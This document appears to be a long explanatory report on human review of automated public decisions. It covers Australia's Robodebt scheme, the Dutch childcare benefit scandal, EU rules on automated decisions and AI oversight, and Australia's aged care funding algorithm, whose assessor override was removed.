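| Serena Wilson | Serious corrupt conduct in 2017 | No referral to prosecutors |
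| Kathryn Campbell | Breached the public service's code of conduct, but not corrupt | Publicly named, but had already left the service |
| Renée Leon, Campbell's successor | Breached the code of conduct | Publicly named, but had already left the service |
| Ten other public servants | Breached the code of conduct | Not named |
| Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, senior officials | Not corrupt | No corruption finding |
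| Scott Morrison | Not corrupt | No corruption finding |

SBS reported the code of conduct findings in 2024. Only people who still worked for the public service could face a penalty, such as a fine or demotion. Leon, who had been in charge when the scheme ended, replied that she had acted as quickly as she could to persuade a government that was attached to it. Although she helped to stop the scheme, she still had to explain why she had not stopped it sooner.

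The anti-corruption body that made the corruption findings had at first declined to investigate, in June 2024. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* quotes its view that it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence. It reconsidered after its inspector criticised its commissioner's handling of a conflict of interest, and a deputy led the new investigation. He used the body's powers to question all six people whom Holmes had referred, which revealed what officials had known. Some of the six made important admissions, but a criminal court could not use these, and the remaining evidence was too weak for a prosecution.

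Holmes had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. The later investigation blamed departmental shortcomings for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this and argued that it supported his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. On this account, the minister had not been told enough to take responsibility for the scheme, and the officials who could have told him did not have to answer to voters.

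### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit to parents in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. In 2013 the press reported that a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system, and politicians demanded tougher checks.

The tax authority chose cases in two main ways. A statistical model gave applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The model considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a practice the Dutch Data Protection Authority declared unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewing official did not learn why a score was high. Special teams also investigated childcare agencies they suspected of fraud. They could stop payments to all the parents who used an agency, and in one Eindhoven case more than 200 families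 lost their benefit.

Once officials had chosen a family, the repayment rule caused most of the harm. Suppose Karim's childcare costs €10,000 a year. He receives €9,000 and owes the remaining €1,000, but has proof of paying only €700 of it. Under a proportional rule, the tax authority would accept costs of €9,700 and pay 90% of them, or €8,730, so Karim would return €270. Under the rule the authority actually applied, he was entitled to nothing because he had not proved his full costs, so he had to return all €9,000. The authority also often presumed that parents with large debts had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused to let them pay in instalments.

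This rule came from the way the tax authority and the courts read the law, not from a program. In Robodebt the calculation itself was unlawful, but in the Dutch case an official could have understood the risk score perfectly and still demanded €9,000 from Karim. Human review of the cases the model selected gave little protection when the reviewer believed the law required the harsh result.

Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo in March 2017 about the Eindhoven case. She concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation, but most parents waited for years. Members of parliament saw her memo only in late 2020, when a parliamentary committee was investigating the affair. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister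 responsible for compensating the parents.

The memo shows that someone inside the tax authority recognized the wrong and reported it nearly three years before the government began to repair it on any scale. But few people saw the memo, so it can't show what an ordinary caseworker knew. A caseworker who looked for legal guidance would have found that the country's highest administrative court supported full repayment.

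### Judges who reviewed their own rulings

Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State. For years the Division held that the law required parents to repay everything if they could not prove their full costs. In October 2019, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law, the Division ruled instead that the tax authority could reduce the amount in proportion.

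*Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), the parliamentary committee's report, criticised judges as well as ministers and officials. The following year the courts published reviews of their own role. Judges seldom explain a ruling outside the judgment itself, so these reviews are among the best evidence of why people with secure posts and authority upheld results that troubled them.

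In *Recht vinden bij de rechtbank* ("finding justice at the district court", 2021), a working group of district judges acknowledged that many of their colleagues had seen how harsh the outcomes were but had generally followed the Division anyway. They wanted courts across the country to apply the same law and expected the Division to overturn any decision that departed from its own rulings. A parent who won in the district court might lose on appeal, after months of false hope. The working group concluded that the district courts should have done more to protect parents.

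The Council of State's review, also from 2021, found that the Division had kept to its strict interpretation for too long. Its judges had valued consistency and legal certainty, and had worked in a political climate dominated by concern about fraud. They had trusted the tax authority a great deal and had not fully understood how their rulings affected families. The Division's chairman, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, apologised to the parents.

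Dutch judges hold office until they retire, so fear for their jobs is a poor explanation. The district judges' reasons were closer to duty, in part to a higher court. Like the antislavery judges whom Cover studied, they believed that the law left them no choice, but the ruling of October 2019 showed that they did have one. Ignorance also played some part, because a judge who saw one family's file could not tell that the tax authority was treating whole groups of parents as suspects, and the authority did not always give the courts complete files.

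Hindsight may have affected these reviews. By 2021 everybody knew that the parents had suffered an injustice, and a judge might sincerely remember having stronger doubts in 2014 than he or she had at the time. The courts were also judging themselves, and it is more flattering to admit to excessive respect for the law than to careless reading. Older records support part of the account. Before 2019 some district judges had ruled in favour of proportional repayment and the Division had overturned them, so those judges must have seen another possible reading of the law at the time. What judges said in 2021 can't be compared with notes from their deliberations, because Dutch courts keep these secret.

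### Where the blame landed

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2016, revised 2019) predicts that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator will take the blame, despite having had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, though a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

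Elish developed the idea from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Many accounts of both accidents emphasised human error, although the design had left people with misleading information or very little time.

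The inquiries into the two benefit scandals criticised ministers and senior officials rather than front-line staff. Holmes also recommended that managers consult their front-line workers properly, and Taylor came out of the Royal Commission with a better reputation than her superiors. The Dutch committee criticised parliament and the courts as well.

Several things may explain the difference. A plane crash takes minutes and has an obvious person at the controls, while these schemes lasted for years and left emails that led investigators to more senior people. Both governments had also abandoned the practice by the time the inquiries reported, so nobody still needed to blame a clerk for it. Finally, these inquiries were exceptional. When a smaller error comes to light inside an office, a manager may quietly blame the caseworker without any commission hearing of it.

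Before the scandals broke, though, the blame did fall on people with little control over the system, the claimants. The Australian government asked Mia to disprove a debt that came from its own arithmetic, and the Dutch government treated parents like Karim as cheats over missing receipts. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that the government had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. Claimants don't operate the system, so applying Elish's definition to them stretches it. But blaming them did protect the system for a while, because each wrong debt looked like one person's failure to keep records.

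Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, look at the institution's side of the same problem. An institution launders its agency when it gives part of the work it is responsible for to a system or another body, and presents that system or body as neutral or reliable. This hides how much the institution caused, so it fails to account for results it should answer for. They compare this with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with legitimate income.

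Their example involves no computer. A university department's chair wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. So the chair appoints a committee that is certain to abolish it, and afterwards says that the committee decided. A chair who appointed the same committee out of a real commitment to shared governance would not be laundering anything, even if the result were identical. Delegation is laundering when it prevents people from demanding the real reasons.

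Robodebt meets much of this definition. Human Services chose averaging, presented the result as a reliable match with tax records, and sent letters that made it hard for recipients to ask how it had calculated the figure. But anyone who focused on the automated system would have missed the most serious misconduct, which was that officials themselves deceived Cabinet and the Ombudsman by leaving things out of documents and misdescribing legal advice.

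The Dutch tax authority relied more on the law than on its risk model when it defended full repayment. The theory is harder to apply here because the highest administrative court agreed with the authority's reading of the law until 2019. An official who honestly believed that the law required full repayment was like the second chair, who had nothing to hide. Those who had read Palmen's memo and still defended the authority's actions in the Eindhoven case had less of an excuse.

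Investigators in both countries identified people who had known or should have known, so blame did not simply vanish into the "rule by nobody" that Arendt might have expected. But no criminal court in either country tried any of those people for it. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but an election was only two months away, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next government. That same January, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The inquiries mostly examined who had read the legal advice and what that person did next, and paid little attention to whose name was on a particular letter.

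## Laws that require a human decision-maker, 2016 to 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people extra protection when a decision about them is fully automated, so an agency may owe a claimant less if an official takes part. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who can understand and stop them. Both laws give agencies a reason to ask officials to sign automated decisions, but neither explains why officials are willing to sign.

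### Decisions made "solely" by computer

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in 2016 and has applied it since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way, and refusing someone a disability allowance does both.

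A program may decide alone only if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Public agencies mostly rely on the third, so a parliament can still let them automate decisions. German administrative law, for example, lets a program issue a decision by itself only where a statute permits it and officials have no discretion.

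Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, it would no longer apply once an official had clicked a button. The EU's national data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidance. Wagner quotes their view that oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, under the guidance a decision is still solely automated if an official routinely applies the machine's decisions without any actual influence on the result.

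Ruth is hard to classify because she can't change the total once the program has calculated it, but she had a good deal of influence on its inputs. Daniel's lawyer would argue that the program alone refused him, while the agency's lawyer would point to the forty minutes Ruth spent asking him about soup and stairs.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in outline, called the rest a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the calculation either, because it had never seen it. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred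 the case had said that a low score almost always led to refusal.

Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily remove the customer's protection. It is less clear how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. Suppose one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and another reads their bank statements and rejects 60. The ruling seems to cover the first bank, while the second bank's case could be argued either way. Even the 98 rejections might come from a careful loan officer who usually agrees with the score, so a court would have to find out how the bank reaches its decisions.

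### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a different approach to some of the same decisions. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is going wrong, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. She must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

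These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits or helping judges apply the law. The same amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. So nobody can yet say whether Article 14 makes officials better at catching mistakes.

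The Act might not help Ruth anyway, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, as a points table does. Article 22 has no such limit. If Ruth worked in the EU, Article 22 might protect Daniel from her program even though the Act probably wouldn't require anyone to oversee it.

### Liable without control

Wagner worried about firms and agencies that escape the rules for full automation by adding a person to an automated system. Each of his seven criteria for spotting such arrangements can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the table below applies them to Ruth.

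| Criterion | What suggests rubber-stamping | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | Forty minutes with Daniel, almost none to examine the total |
| Qualifications | She is not qualified to judge the result | Knows how to interview, not how to set points |
| Liability | She is heavily liable if the system fails | Her name is on the letter |
| Support | She gets little help with a demanding task | Her manager refers questions to head office |
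| Adaptation | She has to fit in with the system | Turns whatever Daniel says into an option on the screen |
| Information | She lacks some of the relevant facts | Knows Daniel's circumstances, but not the reasons for the weights |
| Authority | She cannot change the result, or hardly ever does | Has to ask a supervisor |

Liability suggests rubber-stamping only when the person also lacks control. A surgeon, for example, is heavily liable but really does decide. Wagner gives the example of a self-driving car, whose driver is liable but lacks control. The law usually requires a driver who can take over, but studies he cites found that people need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately again. A driver with three seconds to prevent a crash can therefore do little to stop it.

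Wagner also describes the people who review posts for Facebook, some of them poorly paid contractors in the Philippines. Algorithms choose which posts the reviewers see, the reviewers have a few seconds for each one, and another algorithm checks their answers for consistency. Wagner thinks Facebook employs them partly because it cannot yet automate the work, and partly to suggest that people are in control. He infers the second reason from how the system works and has no direct evidence of the company's intentions.

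Wagner proposes applying the rules for fully automated decisions to these arrangements too. A company would then gain nothing from a powerless reviewer, and would have to give her time and training or admit that the process is fully automated. He also recommends the approach of European aviation law, which is meant to protect front-line staff from punishment for mistakes that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence. Under such a rule, Ruth would answer for recording that Daniel can't dress himself when he said he could, but not for the points.

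### What the claimant can see

The distinction that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues draw between real and apparent influence gives four possible combinations.

| | A person really influences the case | No person influences the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to** | "Manifest humanity": a judge hears a case and decides it | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk announces a refusal she can't change |
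| **No person seems to** | "Faux automation": workers type up receipts that customers think software is reading | "Full automation": a lottery picks the winners |

In 2017, users of the expenses app Expensify found out that it had been sending their handwritten receipts to human workers. Some were dismayed because receipts can be quite revealing.

Faux automation can also happen in a benefits office. A caseworker who tells a claimant that the system won't allow an exception, when her supervisor could approve one, makes a human choice look like a mechanical result. The claimant will then complain about the system, and nobody will ask why the supervisor never saw his file.

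Brennan-Marquez and colleagues struggle to think of a decision where faux automation would be best. They suggest the firing squad, in which one rifle traditionally holds a blank so that each member can believe someone else fired the fatal shot. They also mention unsigned court opinions, which the court issues as a body. Both spread responsibility across a group so that no individual has to bear it, whereas a signature on an automated refusal makes one official responsible for a decision that many people helped produce.

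### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Green sorted his 41 policy documents by what they required. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, as Article 22 does. Another 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined the term precisely, but between them they called for a reviewer who can override the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

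Green thinks the research counts against each of these hopes. People often override algorithms when they should not. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. In London, police who checked the matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were.

He concludes that a rule requiring oversight can do harm by making a poor system look safe. An agency can praise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by saying that staff check it. Austria's employment service did something like this when it called its program objective and precise but also a mere "second opinion". Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, and so did the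 police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling's condition that a risk score must not determine the sentence. He argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. This goes slightly too far, because a score could tip a close case without settling the others. But it is a fair criticism of the court's reason for upholding Loomis's sentence, which was that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

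His general judgment of human reviewers seems too harsh, since the evidence from Allegheny County's hotline and Dane County's bail hearings shows that people can improve on some systems in some offices. But the 41 policies are flawed because they mostly assume this will happen everywhere.

Green would require an agency to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm, and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would have to be able to review the explanation, and the agency could not start using the algorithm until it had approval. This would put the burden on the people who choose the system, who might have to explain why the threshold is 12 points before Ruth had to defend it to Daniel.

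### Deciding what the person is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price blame many failures on what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists that engineers once drew up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they assume that adding a person with the matching strengths will remove a machine's weaknesses. The combination creates new work that people are bad at, such as watching a reliable system for hours in case it fails.

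The 2017 collision of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer, with another ship illustrates the danger of holding a person responsible for an automated system they don't fully control. Ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards. Steering control then passed between stations without the crew realising it, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, which made him what Elish would call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. It later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the system.

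Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say which of their nine roles a person should fill, because different roles need different conditions. To correct errors, Ruth would need to know how the program works. To give reasons, she would need to know why it uses the weights it does. To slow things down, she would only need to be slower than the program, and to preserve a job, she would only need to come to work. These roles may conflict if an agency wants all of them at once, since an officer who is there to cause delay will frustrate a manager who put her there to improve efficiency.

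Professionals have their own interest in which role the law gives them. Crootof and colleagues note that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because it suggests a machine that assists doctors instead of replacing them. The association may be right about what is best for patients, but its members also want to keep their jobs. A law that requires a professional's approval protects her job even when it takes away most of her influence, so she has one more reason to accept that role.

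### A gate and a switch

Article 22 seems to favour someone who must approve each result, while Article 14 calls for someone who can step in. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these are different roles. They call a person a "human in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and a "human on the loop" if the process runs by itself but she can stop it or change the result.

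A person is a gate if letters can't go out until she signs them, even if she signs every one without reading it. If they go out without her signature, she is at most a switch. The Polish job centre clerks were close to being switches, since the computer's profile stood unless they refused it. Ruth is a gate, because the agency can't refuse Daniel without her signature.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone whom an organisation has prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A person who approves every output is not necessarily an overseer, because she may lack both the preparation and the power to find mistakes. They therefore think that a good means of intervening in a system may protect people better than a requirement that someone approve every output.

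Such a person can intervene at different times. She can stop a letter before it goes out. She can check a sample of last week's letters and have the program corrected, which helps later claimants but not Daniel. Or she can set rules in advance, for instance that nobody with a terminal illness should receive an automatic refusal.

How she forms her judgement also matters. A radiologist may examine a scan herself and compare her opinion with the program's, but a clinician who has used a warning system for years may come to think about patients in its categories. She is a weaker check on the system, because she would tend to miss what it misses. Something similar could happen to Ruth if, after a thousand interviews, she hears "my sister chops the vegetables" and thinks only "cooks with difficulty".

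Evidence from welfare offices suggests caution about switches, because officials there deferred most when the program's result stood unless they acted. Baum and Laux could reply that nobody had prepared the Polish clerks for oversight. They also accept that one person may have to fill both roles, and in that case they recommend a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation, or a system that shows where the official's own judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

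Their theory fits the AI Act less well than they suggest. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. This confirmation is an approval step, yet it is part of the Act's own rules on human oversight. An approval step can be real oversight if the people approving can check the result against something, for example by comparing two photographs.

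### What a person can add

The simplest defence of human involvement is that people catch errors, as some reviewers did in Michigan. Green objects that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check them. But a reviewer who predicts worse in general can still catch an error by knowing something important that the program leaves out. *Humans in the Loop* gives the example of a program that estimates a treatment's risks on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. If she is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is useless for her. Her doctor can see that, even without being able to improve the program's estimates for other patients.

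A second defence is that deciding about people by machine offends their dignity. In its strongest version, a program treats a person as a bundle of data, and a human decision-maker corrects this simply by being human. But being human can't be enough, because an official who clicks "approve" without looking is human too. Crootof and colleagues think a weaker version is easier to accept, in which the decision-maker matters because she can listen, take account of unusual circumstances or let someone object. Ruth does listen, though she can't act on most of what she hears.

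How a decision is delivered can matter separately from who makes it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a hospital patient who learned from a doctor on a robot's video screen that he was dying. A qualified human had made the prognosis and was delivering it, but the family was still upset because they wanted somebody in the room.

The third defence is that people need someone to appeal to. An appeal to an official with real power, like the one open to Dutch student grant applicants, could help Daniel more than the signature of an official without that power. But Green points out that the claimant has to notice the mistake, know his rights and wait, often after the harm has happened. Under Robodebt, few people managed this. Appeals therefore work best alongside checks that do not depend on the claimant complaining.

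### Whether people trust a decision more

Several experiments have tested whether a visible official makes people more willing to accept a decision. If so, an agency benefits from her presence even when she corrects nothing.

In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) asked participants to judge the legitimacy of public decisions from short descriptions, which varied details such as the decision's importance, the data used and the number of resulting mistakes. Participants rated algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when a human had a role in governing the system, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The increase was greatest for important matters such as parole, policing and healthcare. Participants also judged human decision-makers more severely than algorithms for the same mistakes.

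Naomi Aoki's *The Importance of the Assurance That "Humans Are Still in the Decision Loop"* (2021) reports a similar finding from an online experiment in Japan. An assurance that humans would remain involved helped the public to trust AI that prepares care plans for older people.

These results fit Goffman's account of the cooler and Meyer and Rowan's account of roles that outsiders expect. But the participants were reading about other people's cases, so they had lost nothing themselves, and they read only a sentence or two about what the human did.

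Human oversight does not always make a decision seem fairer. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues published an experiment in which 267 people considered a loan application. Explanations made the process seem better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made it seem fairer, but they found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), they studied what kind of human involvement people value when an authority uses an algorithm to enforce its rules. They interviewed 21 people and then ran an experiment with 223, varying the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile changed how able, well-meaning and honest the decision-maker seemed. It affected perceived fairness through perceived ability and honesty, so apparently people need to think the person involved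 is competent and will act properly, not just know that she is there.

The loan study may have missed a small effect, and people may expect less human attention from a bank than from a parole board. Even so, the two studies suggest that agencies should not count on a signature to win people's approval, and that a real chance to object may be more effective.

None of these experiments shows how people react when they learn how little the official did. An agency could test this by randomly adding one of two true sentences to its refusal letters, either "an officer reviewed this decision" or "an officer reviewed this decision but could not change the points". If trust was much lower among people who received the longer sentence, the shorter one had been misleading people. Claimants who had met their officer might react differently from those who had only seen a name, so the agency would need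 to analyse the two groups separately.

### The charge of "humanwashing"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) say in *Humanwashing* that developers and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible, without saying what the person does or whether it helps. The charge is similar to that of "greenwashing", in which companies make their products sound kinder to the environment than they are.

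Wilson and colleagues object partly to the metaphor. A remotely controlled robot involves a real loop, in which the sensors send information to the operator and the operator sends instructions back to the motors. Keeping a friend "in the loop" only means telling her what is going on. An official who sees a risk score might be in the loop in the second sense, but the phrase suggests that she has the operator's control. They add that the law rewards this vagueness. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

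Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that people do not automatically improve a system. The review found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, especially in decision-making tasks. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

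A better program can give claimants more correct decisions even if human reviewers make it less accurate. Suppose a program is right in 70% of cases, its reviewers are right in 72%, and together they are right in 75%. The agency then buys a program that is right in 90% of cases on its own but 86% with reviewers. Claimants still get far more correct decisions than before. The review also found that combinations did better than people working alone. An office that replaces unaided officials with a program and human reviewers could therefore gain, though it might gain more by using the program without reviewers.

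The larger problem is recognising humanwashing. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether anybody has evidence for it. They think humanwashing is likely if the person has no evident effect. But there may be no evidence of an effect because nobody has looked for one, and an agency may sincerely believe in its reviewers. Their paper makes an argument without new data, so it can't show how common humanwashing is.

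The charge would be stronger with evidence that an organisation used its reviewers to reassure people, and that it knew the reviewers could do little or avoided finding out. Allegheny County told the public that its workers' discretion would limit harm from its program. That claim had some substance, because the workers often overruled the program, sometimes with good reason. The charge would apply much better to a department that gave the same assurance but allowed ten seconds a case and never counted errors. The official need not be deceiving anyone. Ruth may tell every claimant exactly how the points work, while her agency promises on its website that "a trained officer considers every claim".

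### The step the program left out

Some automated systems make decisions that the law requires a person to make. In 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments in this way. From April 2022 the law let officials choose whether to cancel the payment of someone who had not met certain requirements in time, and they were supposed to consider the person's circumstances first. But the program kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024.

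Each of the 964 people was entitled to have someone consider whether illness, a family crisis or a lost letter explained what had happened, but nobody did. An official who looked at the files might still have cancelled some of the payments.

The law required a choice, and an official can't choose without knowing something about the person and being free to leave the payment alone. Adding an official only to click "confirm" would not have met that requirement. She would have been a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, even though a department could have said truthfully that a human approved every cancellation. At twenty minutes a file, considering all 964 cases would have taken one person about 320 hours, or less than nine weeks' work, spread over more than two years.

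## Aged care assessors and judges who sign AI drafts, 2023 to 2026

Australia's jobseeker program cancelled payments without having an official make the decision, although the law required one. In the country's aged care system, an official does approve the funding that each older person receives for help at home. Since November 2025, however, she has had to approve whatever level the software calculates, so she can't correct a mistake even if she recognises one. A judge who signs a ruling drafted by AI can change any word of it, but she may not have time to find the mistakes.

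### From the interview to the funding level

Support at Home is an Australian government program that pays for services such as nursing, personal care and cleaning for older people who live at home. To join, a person answers an assessor's questions, and the assessor enters the answers into a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Officials told a Senate inquiry in 2026 that an assessment could take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and that about 24% of assessments were done by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

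In an invented case, an assessor named Priya visits Joan, who is 84 and has trouble walking. Priya asks how Joan washes, dresses and moves about the house. The tool includes 11 established clinical tests for problems such as memory loss and depression. Priya uses the ones that apply. She also types a note that Joan's daughter, who does the shopping, is about to move to Perth. Then she runs an algorithm, which uses the answers she selected but not her notes.

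Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe the calculation. The algorithm starts with what Joan can do for herself, then accounts for how well her existing help meets her needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. An official wrote in October 2025 that the Aged Care Rules set out the first two steps but not the regression equations behind the third. Joan could therefore work out only part of her result from the law.

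The program has eight funding levels, ranging from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. If the algorithm gives Joan level 4, worth about $29,700, when Priya expected level 5, worth about $39,700, Joan would get about two fewer hours of help a week at $100 an hour. A second algorithm decides her priority, which affects how long she waits.

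Priya has to accept level 4. Her colleague Tom, an "assessment delegate", then makes the formal decision under the Aged Care Act, but he can't change the level either, so he is only a nominal decision-maker. Priya next writes a support plan, where she can use what she knows about the daughter. If Joan thinks the level is wrong, she has 28 days to ask the department for a review.

### How assessors lost the override

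In May 2025 the guide for assessors still let them accept or adjust the tool's results (HelloCare, 2025). Yet officials told the Senate that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before that guide, to remove the override. A new edition of the assessment manual, which took effect on 1 November 2025, limited overrides to residential care and short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care. For ongoing home support, according to the department's talking points, the result "must be accepted by the assessor".

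The override button stayed on the screen for its permitted uses, and anyone who presses it has to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides regularly and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer as part of managing its contract, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" while people adjusted. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* says that the department awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments in December 2024. An employer therefore has a good reason to discourage overrides, even when its assessors disagree with the results.

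Officials expected objections and prepared answers. One question was how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the correct outcome now that the department was removing assessors' ability to use clinical judgement. Officials answered that the designers had used data from over 22,000 assessments and that the department would keep reviewing the algorithm. Another question was what would happen if a client, assessor or delegate disagreed with a result. Officials described how the client could request a review, but their answer included no way for the assessor or delegate to object.

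The 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the trial data for the department, thought it prudent to run such a system alongside funding decisions for a period before letting it determine them. It said its opinion depended partly on the possibility that a person would still make the final decision, and it did not examine whether the system was good enough to decide without one. The trial also produced little data for some parts of the form. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them.

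The trial therefore supplied data for building an algorithm. But nobody trialled the algorithm itself before its launch, according to Senate hearing evidence reported by Aged Care Guide. The designers also lacked the best kind of data, which would show what care people at each level of need received and how well it worked. They relied instead on experts' estimates of how much support a person would need based on their answers, and experts can disagree about that.

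### The decision "to run the algorithm"

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials what a delegate was for if she couldn't override the tool. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that the delegate checked whether the assessor had filled in the form correctly. She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represented the person, not to set the funding level.

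This division of work is coherent. Priya would answer for what she recorded about Joan, and somebody else would answer for the formula, much as Wagner recommended for front-line staff. Tom could usefully catch a wrongly ticked box on Priya's form. But his name is on a decision about money, and Joan will probably assume that he decided how much she needed. In the terms used by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, Tom has real influence over the form but mostly apparent influence over the funding.

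Dividing the work between assessors and an algorithm works badly if the department blames the assessors' input whenever the algorithm fails. After newspapers reported inhumane results, a spokesperson replied that the algorithm relied on assessors documenting their advice first and that assessors still played a critical role. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took this to mean that bad results were the assessors' fault. The spokesperson did not go quite that far, but the reply did direct attention to people who could not correct the result. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, objected that the output could be entirely wrong even when the assessor's input was right.

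Greg Pugh, a senior official, defended removing the override by saying that, under the previous system, people with similar clinical needs had received very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25% of home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds.

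The first figure is stronger evidence than the unspent money. A gap that large is hard to explain only by some places having older or sicker populations, whereas people may leave money unspent because they can't find anyone to provide the help they need. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, later blamed providers' limited capacity for the government's underspending on aged care, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

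The algorithm treats identical forms the same way, but two assessors may fill in the form differently for the same person. The department could test how much consistency the algorithm has brought by having pairs of assessors interview the same people separately, then comparing the funding levels.

### What the reviews can show

By the time of the hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review since November 2025. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. Later figures in Aged Care Guide, however, show that reviewers had varied or set aside more decisions (132) than they had confirmed (92). Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

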